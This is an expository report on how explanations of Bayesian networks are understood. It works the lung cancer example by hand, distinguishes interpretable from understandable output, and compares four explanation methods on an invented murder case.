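# The prior knowledge needed to read explanations of probabilistic models

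## Bayesian networks and why their results need explaining

Doctors, lawyers and engineers sometimes rely on computer models that calculate how likely something is, given what they have observed. The Bayesian network is among the most common of these models. Its result is a number, such as a 5% chance that a patient has lung cancer. People who have to act on such a number usually want to know where it came from, so researchers have built explanation methods, which are procedures that turn the model's calculation into a text, table or diagram. Even if every probability in an explanation is correct, the reader may not know what a column heading stands for, what an arrow means, or why a test result should change the probability of something that happened years before the test.

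### The parts of a Bayesian network

The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced diagrams of variables joined by arrows in the 1920s. According to *Bayesian Networks* (Pearl and Russell, 2010), researchers developed Bayesian networks from that tradition in the late 1970s to model how people combine what they see on a page with what they expect it to mean. The computer scientist Judea Pearl did much of the early work. The main use of the networks soon became expert systems, which are programs meant to give advice in a specialised field such as medicine.

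A Bayesian network consists of a diagram and a set of tables. Each *node* in the diagram stands for a variable, such as whether a patient smokes. An *arrow* from one node to another means that the second depends directly on the first; the first is a *parent* of the second, and the second its *child*. The arrows cannot form a loop. Each node has a *conditional probability table*, which lists the probability of each of the node's values for every combination of its parents' values. A node without parents needs only one set of probabilities.

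In textbook networks, the arrows usually run from cause to effect, but the mathematics does not require it. In Pearl and Russell's example, an arrow from smoke to fire can represent exactly the same probabilities as an arrow from fire to smoke, though only the second is causal. The arrows in a network that a program has learned from data may show only statistical dependence.

The tables together fix the probability of every possible combination of values. To get the probability of one combination, one multiplies one entry from each table:

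$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i P(x_i \mid \mathrm{pa}(x_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of one variable and $\mathrm{pa}(x_i)$ stands for the values of its parents. Any other probability a user may want from the network follows from this product by adding and dividing.

Users mostly ask how an observation changes a probability. In *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks*, Lacave and Díez call a single observed value a *finding* and the whole set of findings the *evidence*. The *prior* probability of a variable's value is its probability before anyone enters the evidence, and the *posterior* is its probability afterwards. The *target variable* is the one whose probability the reader wants explained.

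### The lung cancer network, worked by hand

In *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín present a network small enough to work through by hand. It comes from a textbook by Korb and Nicholson, and its numbers are meant for teaching, not clinical use. The network has five variables. Pollution and smoking each have an arrow to cancer, which has arrows to the X-ray result and dyspnoea (shortness of breath).

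According to the tables, 30% of patients smoke and 10% live with high pollution. The X-ray is positive for 90% of patients with cancer and 20% of patients without it. Dyspnoea occurs in 65% of those with cancer and 30% of those without. The probability of cancer depends on both parents, so its table has four rows, which appear in the fourth column below.

| Pollution | Smoker | Share of all patients | Probability of cancer in this group | Share × probability |
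|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.00150 |
| High | No | 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00140 |
| Low | Yes | 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.00810 |
| Low | No | 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63 | 0.001 | 0.00063 |

The model needs ten numbers: one each for pollution and smoking, four for cancer, and two each for the X-ray and dyspnoea. Arora and Hazan (2016) point out in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Part 2* that without the diagram, a full description of five yes-or-no variables would take 31. The model needs fewer numbers because some arrows are missing. For example, no arrow runs from smoking to the X-ray, so once we know whether the patient has cancer, smoking makes no further difference to the X-ray.

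The last column of the table adds up to 0.01163. That is the prior probability of cancer, about 1.16%.

Now suppose the X-ray comes back positive. A positive result can arise in two ways. The patient may have cancer and test positive, which has probability 0.90 × 0.01163 = 0.010467. Or the patient may be free of cancer and test positive anyway, which has probability 0.20 × 0.98837 = 0.197674. The posterior probability is the first figure as a share of both:

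$$P(\text{cancer}\mid\text{positive})=\frac{0.010467}{0.010467+0.197674}=\frac{0.010467}{0.208141}\approx 0.0503$$

So the positive X-ray raises the probability of cancer from 1.16% to about 5.0%. The calculation may be easier to follow as counts of patients. Of 10,000 patients, about 116 have cancer, and about 105 of those test positive. Of the other 9,884, about 1,977 also test positive. In total, roughly 2,080 patients have a positive X-ray, and about 105 of them have cancer.

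If the patient is also short of breath, we multiply the two figures by 0.65 and 0.30 before taking the share, and the probability of cancer rises to about 10.3%.

### Against the arrows

The arrow in the diagram runs from cancer to the X-ray, but the calculation just now ran from the X-ray back to cancer. Derks and de Waal (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks*, call this step from effect to cause diagnostic reasoning, and the step from cause to effect predictive reasoning. The same network is ordinarily used for both. In the predictive direction, if we learn only that a patient smokes, the probability of cancer rises to 3.2% and the probability of a positive X-ray rises from 20.8% to 22.2%. In the diagnostic direction, a positive X-ray makes cancer more probable and also raises the probability that the patient smokes from 30% to about 32%, because the result is evidence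 about the patient's habits even though it has no effect on them.

A less obvious pattern appears when one effect has two possible causes. In this network, pollution and smoking are independent, so learning that a patient lives with high pollution leaves the probability of smoking at 30%. Now suppose we know the patient has cancer. The two rows for smokers make up 0.0096 of the total 0.01163, so the probability that the patient smokes is 82.5%. If we then learn that pollution was high, only the top two rows still apply. Smokers account for 0.0015 of their combined 0.0029, so the probability of smoking drops to 51.7%.

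This follows from the cancer table, where smoking multiplies the risk of cancer by thirty when pollution is low, from 0.001 to 0.03, but by only two and a half when pollution is high, from 0.02 to 0.05. Cancer is therefore strong evidence of smoking when pollution is low and much weaker evidence when pollution is high, because high pollution already accounts for a good part of the risk.

This pattern is usually called *explaining away*. In Pearl and Russell's example, a wet pavement makes it more likely that it has rained and that a sprinkler is on. If we then see the sprinkler running, rain becomes less likely again, even though the weather hasn't changed and no arrow links the sprinkler and the rain. A reader who looks only for arrows will miss that the two variables have become connected, and may suspect a mistake. Babakov and colleagues left this kind of reasoning out of the introduction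 they gave to lay participants because they thought it might be too difficult.

### Transparent, and still hard to follow

The lung cancer network consists of four arrows and ten numbers, and a doctor who thinks one of the numbers is wrong can say which. This helps explain why people call such a model transparent. *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (Butz, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) attributes part of the interest in Bayesian networks in medicine to this "apparent transparency", but says that the inference is difficult to explain because it does not imitate human reasoning.

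Lacave and Díez contrast Bayesian networks with older expert systems such as MYCIN, an early medical program that worked with rules. When a physician asked how MYCIN had reached a conclusion, it could list the rules it had applied, which is a familiar kind of explanation. But its way of handling uncertainty was inconsistent and could lead to wrong results. A Bayesian network avoids this defect because it follows probability theory, which prescribes how evidence ought to change a belief. However, it has no list of rules to show, and Lacave and Díez conclude that Bayesian networks need explanation methods more than the older systems did.

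The diagram cannot replace that list because, as Pearl and Russell stress, its arrows stand for connections in the world, not steps in an argument. In larger networks, the steps a program takes can be even less like the diagram. *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* (Pearl, 2014) describes one standard procedure, which first removes the direction of the arrows, then groups the variables into overlapping clusters and passes probabilities from cluster to cluster. A complete record of that computation would be accurate but of no use to most physicians.

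The tables are also hard to understand. Hennessy, Bugarín and Reiter (2020), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language*, doubt that an average user can interpret them, and cite a 1982 study by David Eddy in which people struggled with medical questions that required conditional probabilities. In the X-ray example, someone who reads that 90% of patients with cancer have a positive X-ray may expect a patient with a positive X-ray to have about a 90% chance of cancer. The chance is 5%, because cancer is rare and false positives are much more common.

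Pearl and Russell cite experiments by Tenenbaum and Griffiths which suggest that Bayesian networks capture quite accurately the causal inferences that children and adults make. So people may often reach the same conclusion as a network, at least in simple cases. This doesn't mean they can follow the network's calculation, and when explaining away or a low prior is involved, the conclusion itself can look wrong to them.

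### The evidence, the model and the reasoning

Someone asking for an explanation of the positive X-ray could want different things. Lacave and Díez sort explanation methods by what they explain, and later writers have largely kept their categories.

*Explanation of the evidence* looks for the state of affairs that best accounts for the findings, usually the most probable combination of values for all the unobserved variables. In the lung cancer network, the most probable combination given a positive X-ray is a non-smoker with low pollution, no cancer and no dyspnoea. This combination has a probability of about 42%, and under it the X-ray result is a false alarm. These methods can include more than the reader needs. In a related network that Derks and de Waal use, the most probable account of a patient's shortness of breath covers smoking and bronchitis, but also whether the patient has been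 to Asia.

*Explanation of the model* describes which variables a network has, how they are connected, and how strong the connections are, before the network is applied to any particular case. Lacave and Díez mention programs that put this description into sentences, for example by stating that a cold is very unlikely (0.08). Experts use such descriptions to find errors in a network while building it, and students use them to learn about the subject.

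*Explanation of the reasoning* should make clear how the evidence led to the result, in this case why the probability of cancer rose from 1.16% to 5.0%. Lacave and Díez also include explaining why the network did not produce an expected result, such as why the probability is only 5% after a positive test, and what would have happened with other findings. If the X-ray had been negative, the probability of cancer would have fallen to about 0.15%.

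Derks and de Waal add explanations of decisions, which help users judge whether they know enough to act or should first gather more information. Explanations of reasoning, however, matter most for the rest of this report. Their readers have to make sense of a change in probability, often by reasoning against the direction of the arrows and usually through unobserved variables. How much prior knowledge this requires is seldom written down.

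Butz and colleagues compared four explanation methods in a survey and concluded that anyone who develops a method for explaining a Bayesian network must also state what prior knowledge a reader needs to understand the explanation. This report examines that claim.

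## Interpretable output, understandable output and the knowledge that separates them

A program could explain the positive X-ray in the lung cancer network with a single line: "prior odds 1 to 85, likelihood ratio 4.5, posterior odds 1 to 19". All three figures follow from the network's tables. The prior odds set the probability of cancer before the X-ray, 0.01163, against the probability of no cancer, 0.98837. The likelihood ratio compares how often the X-ray is positive in patients with cancer and in patients without it, 0.90 against 0.20. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds:

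$$\frac{0.01163}{0.98837}\times\frac{0.90}{0.20}\approx\frac{1}{85}\times 4.5\approx\frac{1}{19}$$

Odds of 1 to 19 mean that one patient has cancer for every 19 who don't, which is 1 in 20, the same 5% as before. An epidemiologist could check the line in seconds, but most patients couldn't use it, even though it is correct.

The line is *interpretable* because someone with the required knowledge can trace its relation to the model. It is *understandable* only if its intended readers can grasp it with the knowledge they have. Understandability, unlike interpretability in this sense, involves a reader as well as the output and the model.

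### How researchers use the words

Much of the literature does not distinguish interpretable output from understandable output. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) lists "interpretability", "understandability" and more than a dozen related terms that authors often use interchangeably. Some of the definitions it collects are circular, such as "something is explainable when we can interpret it". Butz and colleagues mention the interpretability of Bayesian networks and ask which explanations people understand, but define neither word.

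Researchers who define "interpretable" disagree about whether interpretability depends on the reader. In 10 of the 15 interviews reported in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), people from industry and academia tied the word to understanding the model itself and its inner workings, regardless of any specific output. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, quotes a definition of interpretability as the degree to which a user understands an explanation and can use it. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) reports Zhou and Danks's view that a model is interpretable only for a particular group (engineers, users or the people it affects), and that each group has its own goals.

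The distinction is fairly common, though it goes by different names. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, separates what an analyst can inspect in a system from what the recipient of an explanation can understand, and treats the recipient's understanding as something to find out by observation. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, require that readers can comprehend an explanation's presentation and interpret its content, and count both as parts of understandability. Their opening definitions are little help because they use the word "understandable" to define both comprehensibility and interpretability. The split between presentation and content is more useful, since someone may be able to read every word of the odds line without knowing what a likelihood ratio is.

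### Explaining something to somebody

Well before the recent debate, Lacave and Díez defined explanation in terms of its receiver. Starting from dictionary entries, they conclude that explaining something means exposing it in a way that is understandable, so that the receiver learns more about it, and satisfactory, in that it meets the receiver's expectations.

An explanation can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. A patient may follow the count of 105 cancers among 2,080 positive X-rays and still be dissatisfied, because the patient wanted to know why anyone uses a test with so many false alarms. Another patient may mistake the X-ray's 90% detection rate for the chance of cancer and be satisfied with the wrong answer.

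Lacave and Díez also distinguish two purposes of explanation. The first is *description*, which means displaying what the model contains or giving intermediate results and further details of a conclusion. The second is *comprehension*, which means helping the user see what follows from the model, for instance how each finding affects the conclusion, alone or together with others. Printing the lung cancer tables would be description, while telling the user that the positive X-ray raised the probability of cancer and that the shortness of breath raised it further would aim at comprehension.

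These labels describe a method's purpose, and a method meant to help users understand a model may fail to do so. Lacave and Díez put a 1990 method by Sember and Zukerman in the comprehension group. It produces sentences such as "The belief in B has augmented due to an increase in its causal support." Here "causal support" is a technical term for the part of a variable's probability that comes from its causes in the network. Lacave and Díez note that these explanations require users to be familiar with the reasoning method. Someone who isn't may think the sentence means that researchers have found new proof of a cause.

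Lacave and Díez consider a user's knowledge of the domain separately from their knowledge of the reasoning method. A lung specialist may know what dyspnoea is but never have heard of a likelihood ratio, and a statistician may be in the opposite position. Lacave and Díez say that an explanation for someone who knows about prior odds and likelihood ratios should be very different from one for someone who has never heard of them. Some systems record what a user knows on a single scale from novice to expert, which could not sensibly place either the specialist or the statistician.

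### Transparent but not understood

Early explanation programs mostly printed the steps of their reasoning. According to *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019), their developers assumed that users would understand the technical information, and considered no user other than the system's designer. The traces were better suited to debugging than to informing anyone else.

Sokol and Flach give a definition that makes this assumption visible. They define explainability as reasoning applied to transparent insights into a model, which someone interprets under background knowledge and within a specific context. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, write it as a formula:

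$$\text{Explainability}=\text{Reasoning}\,(\text{Transparency}\mid\text{Context})$$

The vertical bar means "given", as in a conditional probability, but the formula is shorthand and nobody calculates with it. "Context" covers both the situation in which people use the model and what they already know. The result of the reasoning is understanding. In Sokol and Flach's example, everyone can see an object fall from a table, but how well they understand the fall depends on how much physics they know.

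Readers need to know less when the program does more of the reasoning, which matters when choosing an output. The odds line and the count of 105 patients among 2,080 describe the same result from the same network, but the odds line leaves the reader to turn odds into a probability, while the count leaves only a simple fraction. Sokol and Flach add that their definition implicitly assumes a match between the reader's background knowledge and the form in which the insights appear, an assumption that fails for most patients reading the odds line.

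Sokol and Vogt argue that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for comprehensibility. People who call a model inherently interpretable assume an observer with technical and domain expertise, often without specifying that observer. The odds line makes it hard to dispute that transparency is insufficient. It is less obvious that transparency is necessary, because people can easily understand a sentence that has no basis in the model. If a program wrote that the risk rose because of the patient's age, any reader would understand it, even though the lung cancer network has no variable for age.

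Such a reader has understood the sentence and learned something false about the model. Leue and colleagues address this by treating correctness as a separate requirement. They call an explanation good if it is correct and measurably helps its target group understand, and they include both conditions in their definition of an explanation. Separating the conditions is useful in practice because a false explanation and one that nobody can follow need different repairs.

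### What a reader must already know

The *prior-knowledge requirement* of an explanation output is what a reader must already know to answer a given question correctly from that output. It varies with the question. To say whether the X-ray made cancer more or less likely, a reader of the odds line needs to know what "prior" and "posterior" mean, and that 1 to 19 is a higher chance than 1 to 85. To say how likely cancer is now, the reader must also know that odds of 1 to 19 mean a probability of 1 in 20, not 1 in 19.

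A reader cannot answer some questions from the output, however much they know about odds, because it lacks the necessary information. For example, working out the probability of cancer after a negative X-ray requires the likelihood ratio for a negative result, 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125. The line does not contain this ratio, so the reader would have to get it from the network's tables.

More than one body of knowledge may be enough for the same question. Someone who bets on horses may recognise 1 to 19 as "19 to 1 against" and know roughly what it means, without being able to write down a formula. A statistician may use the formula and know nothing about betting. The requirement is therefore a list of alternatives. If $\mathcal{R}(E,q)$ is the set of all bodies of knowledge that suffice to answer question $q$ from output $E$, a reader $r$ with knowledge $K_r$ meets the requirement when

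$$K\subseteq K_r\quad\text{for at least one } K\in\mathcal{R}(E,q)$$

The reader must have everything on at least one of the lists. In practice, the lists leave out what all the intended readers share, such as being able to read the language.

The reader also has to get the answer from the output. A radiologist who remembers that most positive X-rays of this sort are false alarms might give the right answer without looking at the explanation. A test of an explanation should therefore include comparable people who have not seen it.

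Readers need several kinds of knowledge. Lacave and Díez distinguish domain knowledge from knowledge of the reasoning method. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) add knowledge of visual conventions such as axes and colour scales, which they separate from knowledge of the subject, the model and the data. It also helps to split knowledge of the reasoning method into general probability and the vocabulary of a particular method, because people learn them in different places. The last two rows of the table below cover where the content comes from. Lacave and Díez mention systems that display only the items above an importance threshold, and they note that a network's probabilities may come from data, the literature or expert judgement.

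| Kind of knowledge | Example for the lung cancer network | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain facts | An X-ray can be positive in a patient without cancer | Taking "positive" for a diagnosis |
| Probability | "90% of cancers test positive" differs from "90% of positives are cancer" | Expecting a 90% chance of cancer |
| The method's own terms | "Causal support" is a quantity computed from a variable's parents | Reading it as proof of a cause |
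| Visual conventions | An arrow marks a direct dependence between two variables | Reading the arrows as steps in an argument |
| How the content was selected | The program hides variables below an importance threshold | Assuming that a missing variable has no effect |
| Where the numbers came from | The figures come from a textbook and serve for teaching | Applying the 5% to a real patient |

A developer can expect a physician to know the domain facts, and a statistics course covers the probability. But no general education covers what a particular program's terms mean, what the program leaves out or who estimated its numbers. Readers can learn these things only from the people who built the method or the network, or from someone those people have told. Butz and colleagues, for example, had to explain two labels, "levels" and "infinite", to their participants before they could compare the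 methods.

### Feeling sure and being right

Readers can be satisfied with an explanation and still misunderstand it, so *perceived understanding*, a person's own report of having understood, differs from *tested understanding*, which is measured by correct answers to questions about the output. Butz and colleagues state that they measured only perceived understanding. Butz (2024) returns to the survey in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Medical Decision Making with Bayesian Networks*, and explains that whether clinicians adopt a tool depends on whether they are confident that they understand it. The survey therefore looked at whether participants reached a conclusion, whether they had doubts about it and how confused they felt. This is a reasonable way to study acceptance, but it cannot show that anyone read an explanation correctly.

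People can believe they understand something much better than they do. Sokol and Flach describe this *illusion of explanatory depth* and note that asking people to explain the thing themselves helps to expose it. In a study by Labarta and colleagues, 455 people judged heatmaps, which are coloured overlays that mark the parts of a picture that influenced an image-recognition program. Their average confidence was 73%, and their average accuracy was 51%.

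Other figures from the same study make the result look worse. Participants correctly identified about 70% of the positive cases but only 33% of the negative ones. Answering "positive" at random 70% of the time would give 70% and 30%, so on average the participants did barely better than chance. Heatmaps are very different from Bayesian networks, and the study was designed to compare colour scales and included many participants with visual impairments. It still shows that people can feel fairly sure about an explanation from which they have learned almost nothing.

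Sokol and Flach suggest testing readers' understanding much as schools examine pupils, but they note that a pupil can pass an exam by memorising the answers. Similarly, a reader drilled to multiply odds by a likelihood ratio may produce 1 to 19 every time without knowing what it means for the patient. Questions about a new case, such as a patient who is also short of breath, give better evidence of understanding.

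Labarta and colleagues describe a framework by Speith and colleagues that breaks understanding into six abilities: recognising, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. Leue and colleagues adopt the idea and count a person as understanding something if they have one or several of these abilities. This is a low bar, because a patient who can point to the posterior odds on the page has recognised something but may still be unable to predict how a second finding would change them. A report that readers "understood" an output is therefore hard to interpret unless it also gives the questions they answered.

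### Trees, maps and bare diagrams

A *decision tree* is a chart of questions that branches with each answer and ends in a prediction. Sokol and Flach count a small one as both transparent and explainable, provided that the reader knows how to follow the branches and what the questions refer to. But whether a reader understands the tree depends on what they are asked about it. Sokol and Vogt cite work by Bell and colleagues, who asked people to name the most important feature in a drawing of a tree. People tended to pick the one at the top, which may be wrong. For example, the first question in a tree might be whether the patient smokes, and the next question, for both smokers and non-smokers, whether the X-ray is positive. If the tree predicts a referral to a specialist for every patient with a positive X-ray and for nobody else, smoking makes no difference to the outcome, even though it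 is at the top. A reader could correctly use this tree to find out whether a given patient gets a referral and still be wrong about which feature matters most.

A very large tree requires no more prior knowledge than a small one, because each branch works the same way, but Sokol and Flach observe that many people can no longer take in the structure. Sokol and Vogt cite the old finding that people can hold only about seven items in working memory. Readers who have the required prior knowledge may therefore still not understand the output. It must also be small enough to take in and, as Labarta and colleagues stress, clear enough to see.

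A map without a legend has the opposite problem. Suppose it shows towns joined by red and blue lines. Anyone used to maps can tell which towns are connected, but only someone who knows the mapmaker's color code can tell which connections are railways. The map is interpretable as long as somebody knows the code or can recover it, for example by visiting a few of the lines. If the code is lost for good, the map is no longer interpretable with respect to the railways. If a legend is printed on the map, readers don't need to know the code beforehand.

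The bare diagram of a Bayesian network is a harder case because it seems to need no legend. Lacave and Díez call it the most direct and intuitive way to show what a network contains, but also say that it is only a description and does not aim to improve comprehension. Participants in the survey by Butz and colleagues rated the bare network among the easiest outputs to understand, yet several of their comments were questions about what the arrows meant. The lung cancer diagram shows which variables are directly connected. Someone who knows what a missing arrow means can also tell that smoking is connected to the X-ray only through cancer. Calculating the 5% requires the ten numbers in the tables, and anyone who has them and knows which probabilities they stand for can do it without the diagram.

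### A property of the output or of its readers

One might object that "understandable", on this account, describes the reader, not the explanation. The same line of odds is understandable to statisticians but not to people in a waiting room. If so, a developer who tries to make output understandable is trying to change a property that the output does not have.

Labarta and colleagues disagree, writing that "understandability is an inherent property of the explanation". They want designers to be able to observe and alter it, which is a good reason. But they also say that understandability depends partly on what the individual reader already knows, and it is hard to see how a property that varies with the reader can be inherent in the explanation. Zhong calls the relevant definitions observer-relative and notes that two people may take different meanings from the same display.

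The difficulty mostly goes away if one separates the prior-knowledge requirement from understandability. Once someone has fixed the question, the requirement is a property of the output and stays the same whoever reads it. Understandability depends on both the requirement and the group of readers, just as whether a shelf is within reach depends on its height and on who is reaching. A developer can lower the requirement by replacing odds with counts or by adding a legend. The comparison with a shelf is imperfect because knowledge, unlike height, has no single scale. Replacing the odds with counts helps most patients but hinders someone who needs the likelihood ratio to combine the X-ray with another test.

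The objection still holds in part, because calling an output understandable is an incomplete claim without stating to whom and for which question. Naming a profession may not be enough. Leue and colleagues require an explanation to help any representative of its target group, by which they mean someone with the background knowledge characteristic of that group. Actual groups are less uniform. Only some physicians can work with likelihood ratios, so a claim that an output is understandable to physicians is more informative if it includes the share of them who answered a stated question correctly.

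## Four explanation methods and how twenty readers fared with them

In the murder case that Butz and colleagues used for their survey, Jane and Mark were at the scene. Jane has testified that she had a knife. Mark is dead and has stab wounds. Either Jane stabbed him during a fight, or she dropped the knife and he fell on it.

Vlek, Prakken and colleagues (2016) invented the case and its network to illustrate their explanation method in *A method for explaining Bayesian networks for legal evidence with scenarios*. The two stories, the stabbing and the accident, each start with a probability of 0.001. The evidence raises the probability of the stabbing to 0.97 and that of the accident to 0.01, which leaves 0.02 for anything else. The survey covered four explanation methods, labelled *Tree*, *Scenario*, *Table* and *Language*.

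A reduced version of the network is enough to show how the methods work. It has seven variables and these arrows:

- knife → testimony
- knife → stabbing
- stabbing → wounds
- stabbing → death
- fall → death
- death → body

The testimony, the wounds and the body are the findings. Nobody has observed the other four variables directly.

### Tree: arguments from the evidence

*A Two-phase Method for Extracting Explanatory Arguments from Bayesian Networks* (Timmer, Meyer and colleagues, 2016) says that lawyers and judges may be more used to arguments than to probabilities. Its method therefore turns a network into arguments, such as "Jane says she had a knife, so she had a knife, so she stabbed Mark". Each "so" allows exceptions, as it does in court.

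The first phase doesn't need any evidence. The program starts from the target variable, in this case the stabbing, and looks for variables that could support a conclusion about it. These are its parents, its children and the other parents of its children. The program then repeats the search from each variable it has found, and keeps a list of variables it may not use again, so that no argument runs in a circle. The result is a *support graph*. For the reduced murder case, it contains four lines of support:

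- testimony → knife → stabbing
- body → death → stabbing
- wounds → stabbing
- fall → stabbing

The network has no arrow between the fall and the stabbing, but the program links them because of explaining away. Once we know that Mark is dead, learning that he fell on the knife makes a stabbing less likely. The program also excludes the route from the fall through the death to the stabbing. Otherwise it could produce the argument that Mark fell on the knife, so he died, so Jane stabbed him.

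In the second phase, the program takes the findings and builds arguments along these lines. Nobody observed a fall, so that line produces no argument. If two arguments reach contradictory conclusions, the stronger one defeats the weaker. Timmer and colleagues compare arguments using the likelihood ratio, the measure from the X-ray example.

If wounds like Mark's occur in 90% of cases with a stabbing and 1% of cases without one, the ratio is 90. If the network treats finding Mark's body as impossible while he is alive, the ratio for the step from body to death requires dividing by zero. An argument can therefore have a strength of "infinite", which means that the evidence makes the conclusion certain.

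Readers of the tree have to know that an arrow points from a reason to a conclusion. The network has an arrow from the stabbing to the death, because stabbing someone can kill them, but the support graph has one from the death to the stabbing. Timmer and colleagues think the arrow directions in a Bayesian network are often misleading, and they prove that their method gives the same support graph for any two networks that differ only in arrows that can be reversed without changing which variables depend on each other. This helps someone who sees only the tree, but the survey's participants also saw the plain network, so they may have seen arrows in both directions between the same two events.

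The tree can also become large. Each variable appears once in the support graph if only one path connects any two variables, but can appear repeatedly if there are several paths. The full murder network has many such paths, because each story has arrows to all the events in it.

### Scenario: stories and the evidence for them

Vlek and colleagues also write for judges and juries, but they start from experiments by Pennington and Hastie in which jurors made sense of evidence by forming stories. Their method begins while the modeller is still building the network. The modeller picks a scheme for a type of crime and fills in the details. For example, "Jane stabbed Mark, Mark died" is an incomplete story under a scheme for fights that end in a stabbing, so the modeller adds the fight and the knife.

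Each story then gets a *scenario node*, which represents the whole story and has an arrow to every event in it. If the scenario node is true, each of those events is true with probability 1. Evidence for one event therefore makes the whole story more probable, including its other events. For example, Jane's testimony about the knife also raises the probability that there was a fight. Another node prevents both stories from being true at once.

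The program writes the text by following the arrows between events, using "then" where one event merely comes before another and "therefore" where one causes the other. The first story ends "Then Jane stabbed Mark. Therefore, Mark died." Below each story, the report lists how strongly each finding supports it. The report also points out implausible events (those with a probability of 0.01 or less) and whether any evidence supports them. The accident story has two "evidential gaps", which are implausible events with no supporting evidence: that Mark fell on the knife after Jane dropped it, and that he died from the fall.

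The program measures support by dividing a story's posterior probability by its prior:

$$\frac{0.97}{0.001}=970\qquad\qquad\frac{0.01}{0.001}=10$$

It then translates the result into words. A value above 100 and up to 1,000 counts as "strong evidence to support", and a value above 1 and up to 10 as "weak evidence to support". The combined evidence therefore strongly supports the stabbing and weakly supports the accident.

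The same report, however, rates Mark's body on its own as strong evidence for the accident. A reader who expects evidence to add up may suspect a mistake, because nothing in the list counts against the accident, yet the combined evidence supports it less than the body alone does. This happens because the two stories compete. Mark dies in both, so his body makes both much more probable, but the wounds fit the stabbing far better. Once the stabbing has a probability of 0.97, the accident can have at most 0.03, so the combined support for the accident cannot exceed 30.

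To use these ratings, a reader must know that they describe a change in probability. For example, a story that has become ten times as likely but still has only a 1% chance of being true is rated "weak evidence to support". A reader needs little more than English to understand the stories, but the method can only explain networks built around scenario nodes.

### Table: three levels of detail

*A Progressive Explanation of Inference in ‘Hybrid’ Bayesian Networks* (Kyrimi and Marsh, 2016) describes an explanation method intended for emergency doctors. Its example is a network that predicts whether an injured patient will develop coagulopathy, a disorder in which the blood does not clot properly. The explanation has three levels, and a doctor in a hurry can stop after the first.

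Level 1 lists the findings that matter most. The program removes one finding at a time, recalculates the probability of the target and checks how much it has changed. In the lung cancer network, a patient with a positive X-ray and shortness of breath has a 10.3% chance of cancer. Without the X-ray it would be 2.5%, and without the shortness of breath it would be 5.0%, so the X-ray matters more. Kyrimi and Marsh measure these changes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. This measure gives more weight to a change from 90% to 91% than to one from 50% to 51%.

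The program then divides the listed findings into those that "support" the prediction and those that "do not support" it. In the reduced murder case, the testimony, the wounds and the body would all support the stabbing.

Level 2 lists the unobserved variables next to the target through which the evidence affects it, and how much the evidence has changed the probability of each. For the stabbing, these variables are the knife and the death. Level 3 sorts the findings again, this time by their effect on the level 2 variables. The testimony supports the conclusion that Jane had a knife, and so do the wounds, because a stabbing requires one.

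Removing one finding at a time can hide the effect of findings that support the same conclusion. If the police had both Mark's body and a death certificate, removing either would leave his death certain, so the program would calculate that neither has any effect. Kyrimi and Marsh accept such risks because searching all combinations of findings would take too long in an emergency.

The output's wording requires more from the reader than the procedure suggests. One patient in the paper has an 11% likelihood of coagulopathy, which the program describes as a 14% increase in risk compared with "an average trauma call patient". The increase is relative, so the average patient's risk is just under 10%. A reader who took it to mean 14 percentage points would calculate a negative risk for the average patient.

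In this method, "the average patient" stands for the prior probability. That makes sense in a hospital that treats many trauma patients, but the murder case has no obvious equivalent of an average patient. In the same format, the stabbing would have a 96,900% increase in probability over an average case.

"Support" is also a technical term. Another patient in the paper has a 98% lower risk than average, and for that patient the "supporting" factors are the ones that reduce the risk. Kyrimi and Marsh chose the word because it can describe factors that raise or lower the risk, but a doctor who reads "factors that support coagulopathy" as a list of dangers would think these factors raise this patient's risk.

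The first line of the table is even harder to understand. It gives the percentage of change that the program treated as insignificant, which is 50% for one patient and 0.1% for the other. The table does not explain that the figures differ so much because the program keeps lowering its threshold until at least half of the findings are on the list.

### Language: the most probable account in sentences

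Butz, Hommersom and van Eekelen published the fourth method in 2018, and Butz's doctoral thesis describes it again. The method explains the most probable combination of values for all unobserved variables and has no target variable. Its text for the murder case therefore describes what most probably happened overall, without singling out whether Jane stabbed Mark.

The program begins with the evidence and looks for the value of another variable that is most probable given that evidence. It adds this value to a chain, then looks for the next most probable value given everything in the chain so far. If a value does not belong to the most probable combination, the program skips it. In an example from the thesis, a patient has high blood sugar. The chain continues with recent food intake (0.9194), no diabetes (0.7306) and well-functioning insulin-producing cells (0.827). Multiplying these gives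 the probability of the whole account:

$$0.9194\times 0.7306\times 0.827\approx 0.55$$

To keep the text short, the program drops earlier links that have little effect on the step it is explaining. It then fills in sentence templates, using nine phrases from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely" in place of the numbers. For the murder case, the templates would give something like "The observed evidence stab wounds is best explained by Jane stabbing Mark. Given Jane stabbing Mark, death of Mark is highly likely." A user who disagrees with a step can replace it, and the program builds an alternative account from that point.

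These sentences are harder to understand than they look. "Best explained by" refers to the most probable next value, which may not be an explanation in the ordinary sense. In a breast cancer example from the thesis, a patient's age and the absence of nipple discharge are "best explained by" the absence of distortions in the breast tissue, although breast tissue cannot explain someone's age. The templates also have different openings, such as "with the prior explanation" and "in the pre-established combination". Both introduce the next step, but a careful reader may look for a difference between them. Some sentences express likelihood twice, as in "will most probable be highly likely".

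The breast cancer network has 16 variables, and its explanation fills a long paragraph. Butz calls the explanation "clearly not trivial" but believes physicians could understand it.

### Twenty detectives

The papers that introduced the methods demonstrated them on worked examples, whereas Butz and colleagues showed all four to 20 people from different professions. Three said they had basic knowledge of Bayesian networks, nine had heard of them and eight had not. Some answered questions in interviews and others answered the same questions online.

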